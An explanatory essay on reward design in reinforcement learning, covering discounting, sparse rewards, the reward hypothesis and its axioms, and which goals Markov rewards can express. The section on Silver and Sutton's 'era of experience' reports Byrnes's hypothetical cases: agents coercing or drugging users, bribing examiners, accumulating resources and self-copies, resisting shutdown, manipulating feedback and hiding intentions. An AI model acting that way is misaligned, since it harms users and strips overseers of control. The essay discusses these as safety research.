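# Reward design and long-term preferences in reinforcement learning agents

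## Rewards, returns and what counts as a long-term preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go, chess and poker, to cool data centres and, more recently, to train large language models to reason about mathematics and code. A person writes a rule that scores what happens, rather than listing the correct actions, and a training algorithm changes the system so that its scores rise.

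One claim is that reinforcement learning agents cannot form long-term preferences unless people build long-term structure into the reward by hand. This claim mixes technical and everyday terms, and it is true, false or empty depending on how those terms are interpreted.

### The loop

The agent is the learning system, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. In a maze, the observation might be the agent's current cell, the actions might be moves in the four compass directions, and the reward might be −1 for every step before the exit. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. The standard kind of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current step.

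The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning changes the network's weights. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game, one run through a maze or one attempt at a maths problem, and the agent starts afresh after each one. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The value of a situation under a given policy is the average return the agent would collect from there onwards.

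Reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase its expected return rather than its next reward. A move that brings no reward now can have a high value because of what it leads to, so the textbook setup does not in itself make an agent short-sighted. Some simple rewards also add up to something a person would recognise as a goal. Knox gives two examples in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches the exit, its expected return is minus the average number of steps to get out. If it gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, its expected return is the probability of winning.

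### Discounting

Most work adds one more ingredient, the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of the discounted return from time *t*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The reason for discounting is partly mathematical. In a task that never ends, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, and two policies with infinite returns are hard to compare. With a discount factor γ below 1, the same rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

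Discounting limits how long it is worth waiting for a larger reward. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 100 after *k* more steps. With a discount factor of γ, the later reward counts for 100γ<sup>*k*</sup>, and the two are equal when *k* = ln(0.01)/ln(γ). For γ = 0.99, that is about 458 steps. If the larger reward is further away than that, the agent gets a higher discounted return by taking the 1. For γ = 0.999, the limit is about 4,600 steps.

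| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps until a reward counts for 1% | The same at ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 4.4 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 | 458 | 46 seconds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | just under 8 minutes |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 9,208 | about 15 minutes |

The last column uses the time step that Knox calls common in research on autonomous driving. At that step, even with γ as high as 0.99, a crash one minute ahead has almost no effect on what the agent learns.

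The second column gives a common rule of thumb for how far ahead an agent effectively plans. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes agents that learned to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm while it ran. At γ = 0.99 they did well on small problems but failed badly on large ones, where episodes ran far past 100 steps. The paper's conjecture is that they failed because the episodes were so much longer than the agents' planning horizon.

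Raising γ towards 1 helps up to a point. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) tested this on NetHack, a long dungeon game, using PPO, a widely used training algorithm. Returns rose as γ increased to 0.9995, but performance collapsed above that value. According to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), researchers usually attribute such failures to errors that build up when an algorithm estimates values over many time steps. The paper adds that lowering γ does not solve the problem when the task is long and the only reward comes at the end.

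It is easy to run together two different uses of γ here, and Knox keeps them apart. One discount factor belongs to the problem and fixes which policies count as better. The other is a setting of the training algorithm, usually 0.99 or less, which engineers keep low for stability. The first kind really does change what is best. If one loop pays 1 and then 0, and another pays 0 and then 2, the first wins for γ below 0.5 and the second for γ above it. The algorithm's setting is a compromise, and an agent may act short-sightedly because of it even though the stated objective reaches much further. (Whether any fixed discount factor can suit every long-term goal is a separate dispute.)

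### How a reward changes a policy

The simplest training rule that works directly on the policy is the basic policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, α for a small step size, and π<sub>θ</sub>(A<sub>t</sub> | S<sub>t</sub>) for the probability that the policy gave to the action the agent took. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make this action more likely in this situation. It is multiplied by the return, so a larger positive return increases the action's probability more, and a negative return reduces it.

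The rule does not require a reward to come soon after the action. If an agent wins at move 300, the opening move gets credit, scaled down by the discount. So does every other move, including the bad ones, and the useful moves stand out only over many games. A distant reward can therefore shape an early choice without any intermediate rewards, but the learning may be slow and noisy.

If every reward is zero, then G<sub>t</sub> is zero, so the product in the update rule is zero and the weights don't change, whatever the agent did. Suppose a lock opens after twenty correct left-or-right choices in a row and gives a reward of 1 when it opens. A policy that guesses will open it about once in a million attempts (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576). The agent learns nothing from the failed attempts before its first success.

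Language-model training has the same problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) works with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each. When all the attempts fail, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. This was common. On a set of hard maths problems, ordinary GRPO left about 65% unsolved even with sixteen tries at each.

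*ExTra* (2026) proves that whenever all attempts in a group earn the same reward, zero or not, the part of the gradient that comes from reward is exactly zero. A group of attempts that all earn zero therefore teaches the model nothing about the task. The model's weights can still change, though, because many setups also include a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these updates may make a model drift or even unlearn.

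Beliaev got around the problem without changing the reward, which was still 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The method gave the model the opening of a correct solution, just long enough that about half its attempts succeeded, and withdrew this help towards the end of training. The model then received the reward often enough to learn from it, but the method requires reference solutions. With the same training compute, the smallest model's accuracy on unseen problems was 2.1 times what it was with ordinary GRPO.

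### The two jobs of a reward

That experiment separates two things that a single reward function usually does at once. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe these as defining the task and laying down the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. They credit the distinction to *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), which uses chess as an example. The designer wants the agent to win. A reward for winning expresses that goal exactly, but it comes only once a game. A bonus for taking the opponent's queen comes sooner and gives the agent more to learn from, although capturing queens isn't the goal.

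Sorg proposes two separate functions. The designer's reward judges the agent, and the agent's reward guides it. The design problem is then to pick the guiding reward *r* that does best by the designer's standard:

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, G^{\text{designer}} \mid \text{agent guided by } r \,\right]$$

The best reward to give an agent may differ from the designer's own. Sorg attributes the benefit of using a different reward to the agent's limits, such as shallow planning or a poor model of its surroundings. On this account, hand-made structure in the reward compensates for a weak learner and is not part of the goal. If that is right, the need for such structure should shrink as agents and training methods improve.

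Mixing the two jobs is risky. Knox considers a grid where the agent should reach the exit quickly, and a designer who pays 1 for each step towards the exit and 0 for any other. With no discounting, the best policy under that reward never leaves the grid, because the agent can keep stepping back for 0 and forward for 1. Adding rewards to guide the agent is known as reward shaping, and practitioners seldom keep these rewards separate from the real objective. Of the autonomous driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined in full, eight used shaping, and none of those eight distinguished the shaping rewards from the rest of the reward.

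### Three things people call a persistent goal

A long-term preference here means a ranking of outcomes or histories that reaches far beyond the next few steps. Any reward function with a high enough γ supplies such a ranking, since we can calculate the return of each history and compare them. That ranking belongs to the objective, and the trained agent may or may not have anything like it. The phrase "persistent goal" tends to obscure this distinction and covers at least three different things.

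**An objective with a long horizon** is a property of the training setup, so one can identify it from γ and the episode length without examining the agent.

**An aim kept across settings** is a property of the trained policy. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They expect such goals to carry over to situations unlike those in training. A long horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient for an aim to persist in this way. A robot that avoids bumping into walls in any building has a persistent aim, even though that aim concerns only the next second or two. An agent that has mastered a thousand-step maze may no longer find its way through if the maze is repainted.

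An agent may learn an aim that extends beyond the episode or beyond training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines training that rewards an agent for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. "Get coins in the next ten minutes" and "get coins over all time" can earn the same reward, so training may leave the agent with either aim. Nothing that happens after the ten minutes affects the weight updates, so the updates don't directly push towards the longer aim. They push against it only when it leads the agent to collect fewer coins within the ten minutes.

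The window is hard to identify because an agent's incentives may not stop at the end of what its designers call an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes this chosen unit from the period over which training actually pressures the agent. Krueger and colleagues tested the difference in 2020 with a game in which an agent can each day take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, one would expect the agent to take the 1, and with plain policy gradients it did. With Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, some agents learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later episodes.

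### Two readings of the claim

On a trivial reading, the claim is that an agent learns no preferences without a reward signal. This follows directly from the policy-gradient rule above. Sajid and colleagues make the same point in *Active inference* (2019), noting that plain reinforcement learning has no natural way to learn behaviour without a reward function. Their alternative, active inference, is a framework from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it assigned a high probability in advance. Some of these agents acquire their preferences with no reward in training or testing, as in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021). One could reply that they still have a reward under another name, and *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) holds that specifying such preferences by hand amounts to designing a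 reward function. But if every learning signal counts as a reward, the trivial reading is true by definition and rules nothing out.

The substantive reading, which could be false, is that a reward without hand-made long-term structure yields no long-term preference. Hand-made structure means terms that somebody wrote for the intermediate stages of a particular task, such as the bonus for the queen. A high γ is also a design choice, but an engineer can apply that one number to any task, and counting it as hand-made structure would make the claim closer to trivial. An agent that had learned from wins and losses alone, and that regularly gave up material early to win much later, would be evidence against the claim as far as long horizons go. Its play would provide little evidence about whether it keeps that aim in a different game or after training stops.

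Five views of how reward relates to lasting goals bear on the substantive reading:

1. A well-chosen reward can state any goal, however distant, as something to maximise in total over time.
2. Rewards that depend only on the current step leave out some long-term goals, whatever numbers the designer picks.
3. Reward shapes an agent's aims during training without becoming one of them, so a long-term reward need not produce a long-term aim, and a short-term reward need not rule one out.
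4. A written reward is only evidence of what people want, and an agent that takes it as the final word will go wrong where its author failed to think ahead.
5. Agents can form preferences without a reward, out of their own experience and expectations.

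## The view that a well-chosen reward can state any goal

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. If that is right, long-term preferences need no special mechanism. The designer has to find a reward whose total is highest when the desired long-term outcome happens, and the agent has to learn to maximise that total.

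People who hold this view tend to distrust hand-made intermediate rewards, such as a bonus for taking a queen in chess. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, warns that an agent may pursue captures even if it loses the game.

### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further than the reward hypothesis, which concerns only which goals a reward can state. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward, whichever goal an agent pursues. One of their examples is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. The reward specifies none of these steps, which become necessary because the world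 is difficult.

The best evidence for this view is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing itself. Its reward was 0 until the last move of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences, learned to trade influence against territory, and played safe when ahead. The same method worked in chess and shogi. This counts heavily against the claim that long-term structure has to be designed by hand, at least over the length of a game.

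Many algorithms also learn to estimate the value of each situation, which helps them learn how early moves affect a distant result. Once an agent has learned that a certain kind of position usually leads to a win, it can learn from reaching such a position before the game ends. The estimate guides learning as a bonus for taking the queen would, but the agent learns it from its own experience.

Silver and colleagues qualify the thesis. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they write that learning from long or endless streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. The pebble reward provides this feedback because the agent receives a reward for every pebble, whereas a reward for one event thirty years away provides none along the way.

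Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complained that its proponents argue for it by pointing out that observed solutions are consistent with it. His complaint seems fair for some of their examples. They describe a squirrel's perception, memory and bluffing as serving to reduce hunger, but almost any behaviour can be explained that way after the fact. The complaint is less fair for AlphaZero, whose designers fixed the reward before anyone knew what the program would do.

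### When a suitable reward exists

None of this proves Sutton's original hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues tried to find exactly what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold.

A goal here is a preference over histories. A history is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to some point, and a goal ranks any two histories, however long. The goal does not refer to the environment, which only determines which histories can happen. Because histories can depend on chance, the goal must also rank lotteries, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. One policy is at least as good as another if, at every length from some point onwards, its lottery over histories is at least as good as the other's.

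They then take four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and illustrate them with food:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Being equally happy with an apple or a banana is fine. Having no view at all, as some people have none about justice against mercy, is not.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C, so preferences never go round in a circle.
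- **Independence.** Suppose one coin gives an apple on heads and another gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, whatever the odds of heads, so long as they are the same for both.
- **Continuity.** If an apple beats a banana and a banana beats chocolate, then at some odds a gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

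Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions exactly when there is a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each history, such that the preferred lottery always has the higher average utility.

From here a reward is easy to construct, provided it may depend on the whole history. Let *h* be the history so far and *t* the latest step, meaning one observation and one action. The reward is the change in utility that the step brings:

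$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

If the utility of a history goes 0, 0, 3, 10 as it unfolds, the rewards are 0, 3 and 7, and they add up to 10. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is always the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. A reward can therefore express any long-term preference that meets the four axioms.

The formula can be hard to apply because the reward depends on *h*. With ten possible observations and four actions, each step has 40 possible outcomes, so there are about 10<sup>32</sup> possible histories after 20 steps. Some goals need only a short summary of the past, such as a count of coins collected. But in general a preference may depend on any detail from any moment, and Bowling and colleagues point out that computing the reward may then require a complete memory of the history. An agent with limited memory or a limited outside observer may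 be unable to compute it. The formula also doesn't help the designer decide what to want, because it takes *u* as given.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues next ask when a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step, would do. This takes a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step *t* in front of both. The axiom is that this multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, that depends on the step and not on the futures:

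$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

Their own statement avoids utilities and uses only indifference (written ~) between two lotteries. With *q* standing for 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), the condition is:

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A$$

The simplest case is γ(*t*) = 1, where *q* is one half and both lotteries are fair coin tosses. Say A is a concert, B is a dull film and *t* is an hour in a queue. One toss gives either the queue and then the concert, or the film straight away. The other gives either the queue and then the film, or the concert straight away. A person whose γ is 1 doesn't care which toss they get, because they mind the hour equally whichever event it delays. A person who minds waiting more for the concert than for the film has a γ below 1.

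The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward *r* and a discount γ, both depending only on the current step, such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *h* is now the history that follows *t*, and the empty history has utility 0. The proof is short. Let B in the first equation be the empty history. The equation becomes *u*(*t*·A) − *u*(*t*) = γ(*t*)*u*(A), and calling *u*(*t*) the reward *r*(*t*) gives the result. In the other direction, write the formula once for A and once for B and subtract. The reward cancels and the fifth axiom is left.

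Applied three times, the formula gives

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

If γ is the same number below 1 at every step, this is the ordinary discounted return. If γ is 1 at every step, a reward a million steps away counts as much as one now. If γ drops to 0 at certain steps, the stream breaks into episodes. On this account, the preference determines γ, so the designer doesn't choose it. The theorem also doesn't require rewards at intermediate stages, so *r* can be zero at every step except the one the designer cares about.

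In practice, the goal usually belongs to the agent's designer, not the agent. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. The designer ranks histories of the designer's own observations, which may include things the agent never sees, and sends the agent rewards that are already discounted.

The result holds only for goals that satisfy its axioms. The fifth axiom excludes goals in which an earlier step reverses the ranking of what follows, and these include some of the known tasks that no Markov reward can express. Goals that limit an average can also violate independence, one of the first four axioms. Suppose a self-driving taxi must use no more than 12 units of energy a trip on average, and should otherwise be fast. A slow trip uses 10 units and a fast one uses 14, so the slow trip ranks higher. Mixing each of them half and half with a very economical trip that uses 6 units gives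 averages of 8 and 10, both within the limit, so the mixture with the fast trip ranks higher. Independence forbids this reversal, so no reward, even one that depends on the full history, can reproduce this ranking through its expected total.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that such objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. It would be equally reasonable to conclude that the notion is too narrow, since an energy budget isn't obviously irrational. Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley make a related argument against Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, where they object to reducing every objective to one number. David Abel, who worked on the theorem, later called the reward hypothesis one of the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), written with Ho and Harutyunyan.

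### From "a reward exists" to "a person can write it"

If a goal satisfies all five axioms, an algorithm from Bowling and colleagues can build the reward from the preferences. It sorts every possible step, and every step taken twice in a row, from worst to best. For each one, it finds the odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good, then calculates *r* and γ from those odds. The amount of work grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps.

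With 40 possible steps, that means ranking about 80 items, which a patient person could do. But for a robot with a small greyscale camera (84 by 84 pixels, 256 shades), the number of possible observations has about 17,000 digits. Nobody can rank those one at a time, so a designer has to write a rule that covers many at once, such as "give a reward of 1 if the cup is on the table". The theorem doesn't guarantee that this rule matches the preference in cases the designer never considered.

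The algorithm also needs consistent answers. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, when day 100 arrives, want the $100 at once. It is then unclear which preference the reward should express. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing between stating a goal and behaving well in pursuit of it. This is an adequate defense of the theorem, which concerns goals that somebody can state rationally, but a designer still has to obtain such a statement from a real person.

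*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the danger with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter. A reward that matched what Midas wanted may well have existed, but he asked for a different one.

### Rewards that people can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a way to avoid having to get the reward right the first time. They expect future agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, and to pursue goals such as improving someone's health or discovering a new material. A single step might serve the goal even if it brings no benefit, or even does harm, in the short run.

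The rewards would be "grounded", meaning they come from the measured consequences of an action instead of a person's advance opinion of it. An agent that wrote a cake recipe would get its reward from people who had eaten the cake, rather than from an expert who had read the recipe. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards because they think an agent whose reward is an expert's opinion can't discover strategies that the expert underrates.

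The adjustable part has two levels. At the lower level, a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and training changes the network so that it picks better signals. A little human feedback would then guide a large amount of learning. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would get a new reward when people showed concern, well before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

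This proposal moves the problem of writing a reward but doesn't remove it. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* lists questions it leaves open, including which observations should become rewards and which signal should take priority when two conflict.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motivations, published a much harsher reply in April 2025, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this kind and will probably need long-term goals, but objects to the rewards. A capable agent rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps could force its user to exercise by threatening to kill them, drug them to sleep, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could gather money and copies of itself in case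 they were useful, or bribe the examiner. The long horizon makes this worse, because over five years almost any goal gives an agent a use for resources and a reason to avoid being switched off.

Byrnes considers the two-level scheme separately, though with some uncertainty about what Silver and Sutton have in mind. Such a system might set the weights on 100 real-world signals according to whether the user presses a "good" or a "bad" button. If every weighting leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. Byrnes calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". Using the user's feedback as the reward also fails, because an agent can coerce or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

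The claim that every weighting is dangerous is an extrapolation from a handful of imagined cases, and neither side offers an experiment. They disagree most about timing. Byrnes accepts that engineers can now watch an agent misbehave, switch it off, change the reward and try again, and he expects this to keep working for some time. It stops working when an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example assumes that people correct the agent while they still can.

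Byrnes thinks that using a short-term reward instead, say for fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger but would also give up the long-term planning that made the proposal attractive.

In the comments under the post, Byrnes concedes that many ambitious goals don't require anyone to write a detailed reward. Instead, a person could press a button only once they are sure that, for instance, the agent really has earned a billion dollars. People can judge such results without understanding the steps, just as they can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This only works with agents that can learn from very sparse rewards, which Byrnes expects to arrive before human-level AI. It fails if the agent can seize the button or if people are poor judges of the result. Byrnes argues that an agent rewarded for research on AI safety would learn to produce work that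 convinces people, whether or not it was correct.

A commenter doubted that capability and safety can be separated so neatly. The commenter argued that if agents learn to produce papers and code that only look good, their abilities will stall too, and developers will have to solve the problem to make progress. Byrnes answered that a company can withhold the reward until the product demonstrably works, so commercial pressure would lead companies to fix the visible failures and leave the others.

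Silver had already discussed the paperclip worry on DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change what it was optimising. He stressed that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes responded that the agent could then earn more reward by altering the people who give the signals. Sutton replied to the post on X within a day or so, and Byrnes answered there.

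In the post, Byrnes describes the problem as probably solvable by some combination of reward function and training environment that would make a highly capable agent care about people. But Byrnes objects that nobody yet knows how to write down such a reward.

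## The view that step-by-step rewards leave out some long-term goals

A more basic objection than Byrnes's applies even to toy agents. If each reward may depend only on the current step, for some goals no choice of reward values works. The fifth axiom in Bowling and colleagues' theorem already implies this, but it gives little intuition for which goals are lost or how easily a designer can recover them.

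### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Bob learns whichever behaviour earns the highest expected return, and Alice can influence him only by choosing the reward function and perhaps the discount factor γ. This setup separates what Alice wants from whether rewards can convey it. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare reward to a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way.

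Alice's task can take three forms. She can name a set of acceptable policies, which should all earn the same top return while every other policy earns less. She can rank policies from great to terrible, possibly leaving some pairs unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. A state describes the current situation, and both the policy and the reward depend on it. Ranking trajectories can express a task such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point in under twenty".

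Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

### One pill a day

The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, where the agent's action doesn't affect the next state. For example, suppose a care robot should give a patient one pill a day, at breakfast or at dinner. The state is the time of day. Action 1 is giving a pill and action 2 is skipping it. "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" are acceptable, "1 then 1" is a double dose, and "2 then 2" is a missed dose.

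Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the rewards for the two actions at breakfast, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ the rewards at dinner, already discounted if γ is below 1.

| Policy | Return | With *b*₁ = 5, *b*₂ = 3, *d*₁ = 3, *d*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 then 2 | *b*₁ + *d*₂ | 6 |
| 2 then 1 | *b*₂ + *d*₁ | 6 |
| 1 then 1 (double dose) | *b*₁ + *d*₁ | 8 |
| 2 then 2 (missed dose) | *b*₂ + *d*₂ | 4 |

The acceptable policies use each of the four rewards once between them, and so do the unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total:

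$$(b_1 + d_2) + (b_2 + d_1) = (b_1 + d_1) + (b_2 + d_2)$$

Suppose both acceptable policies earn the highest possible return, *V*. Their returns total 2*V*, so the returns of the two unacceptable policies also total 2*V*. Neither of those can earn more than *V*, so each earns exactly *V*. All four policies are therefore optimal, and Bob has no reason to avoid the double dose. The numbers in the last column are worse, because they make the double dose the best policy.

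Alice could relax the requirement and let the acceptable policies earn slightly different returns, provided each earns more than both unacceptable ones. This is also impossible, because the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues add that changing γ doesn't help, and neither does changing how the environment moves between the two states. The reward at dinner doesn't depend on what happened at breakfast, even though that determines whether a pill at dinner is right.

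### Testing whether a reward exists

Alice doesn't have to find such contradictions by hand. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Here ρ<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. Anyone who knows how the environment works can calculate these weights. Only the rewards are unknown, so each requirement that one policy outperform another is a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist.

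It is enough to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is because any bad policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and those steps must pass through a neighbour. In the pill task, "1 then 2" must beat "1 then 1", so *d*₂ must exceed *d*₁, but "2 then 1" must also beat "2 then 2", so *d*₁ must exceed *d*₂.

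The method's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task description. If the designer may use only a fixed, finite set of reward values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard. The method also requires a complete model of the environment, which designers of reinforcement learning systems usually lack.

Abel and colleagues used this test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many had a suitable reward. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied six parameters, including the number of states, the discount factor and the number of acceptable policies. In nearly every condition, some tasks had no suitable reward. The clearest trend was that the share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable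 policies became less alike.

This shows that the pill task isn't an isolated case, but it gives little indication of how often a real designer would encounter the problem, because people don't pick acceptable policies at random. Someone who accepts two policies usually accepts them for the same reason, and a reward may be able to express that reason.

### "Always move in the same direction"

Another example from Abel and colleagues looks more like an ordinary instruction. An agent on a grid may go up, down, left or right, but must then keep going in that direction. The state is the agent's position.

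Suppose an agent on a grid may start in any cell and should keep moving in one direction, whichever it chooses. If "always up" is optimal from every cell, then going up is an optimal action in every cell. The same holds for the other three directions, so all four actions are optimal everywhere, and an agent that zigzags does as well as one that goes straight. An agent that entered a cell from below should go up, and one that entered from the left should go right, but both get the same reward for going up from that cell.

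The task becomes easy once the state also includes the first direction the agent took. The reward can then be 0 for the first move and for each later move in the same direction, and −1 for anything else. Only an agent that never turns gets the highest possible return, which is 0. A grid of 100 cells now has 500 states, since the stored direction can be one of four or "none yet". The pill robot needs only a yes-or-no record of whether it gave a pill at breakfast.

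Reward machines are a general way of adding this kind of memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues define one in *Reward Machines* (2020) as a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a rule for the reward in each state. In their running example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state, where reaching the office earns nothing. Picking up coffee moves it to a second state, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

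The reward for entering the office is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, so the robot's position alone doesn't determine it. When the machine's state is combined with the position, the reward depends only on the current step, and standard algorithms apply.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that ordinary machines also can't represent noisy rewards, such as the price of ore whose purity varies, and proposes a version that outputs probability distributions.

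### One discount factor for everything

The designer also has to choose the discount factor, γ, and usually picks one value for all situations. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) constructs a set of preferences that no single value of γ can represent.

A walker travels along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It is possible to drop down one level at a time but not to climb back. Pitis assigns these utilities, among others:

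| Start | Plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| High | Stay high forever | 50 |
| Middle | Stay in the middle forever | 0 |
| Middle | Drop to the low path now | 80 |
| Middle | Take one more step, then drop | 70 |
| High | Drop now, and drop again at the next step | 70 |
| High | Take one more step, then drop twice | 60 |

Let *R*<sub>M</sub> be the reward for a step along the middle path and *R*<sub>H</sub> the reward for a step along the high one. The fourth row is one middle step followed by the plan in the third row, so 70 = *R*<sub>M</sub> + 80γ. In the same way, the last two rows give 60 = *R*<sub>H</sub> + 70γ. Subtracting,

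$$R_M - R_H = 10(1 - \gamma)$$

A reward repeated forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) times as much as the same reward received once, so for every γ below 1, staying in the middle forever comes out exactly 10 better than staying high forever. But the walker actually prefers staying high forever, by 50.

The conflict disappears if γ can differ between paths. If each high step has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, staying high is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and taking one more high step before dropping twice is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required. A middle step has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875.

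Pitis proposes seven axioms for rational preferences, and the walker satisfies all of them. Four are close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The others require, roughly, that actions that can never occur make no difference, that a plan's ranking doesn't change once the agent has taken the first step, and that what happens far enough in the future eventually stops mattering. Together, the axioms imply a discount that depends on the state and action and may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Researchers are still working on discounts that vary by state, as in *AdaGamma* (2026).

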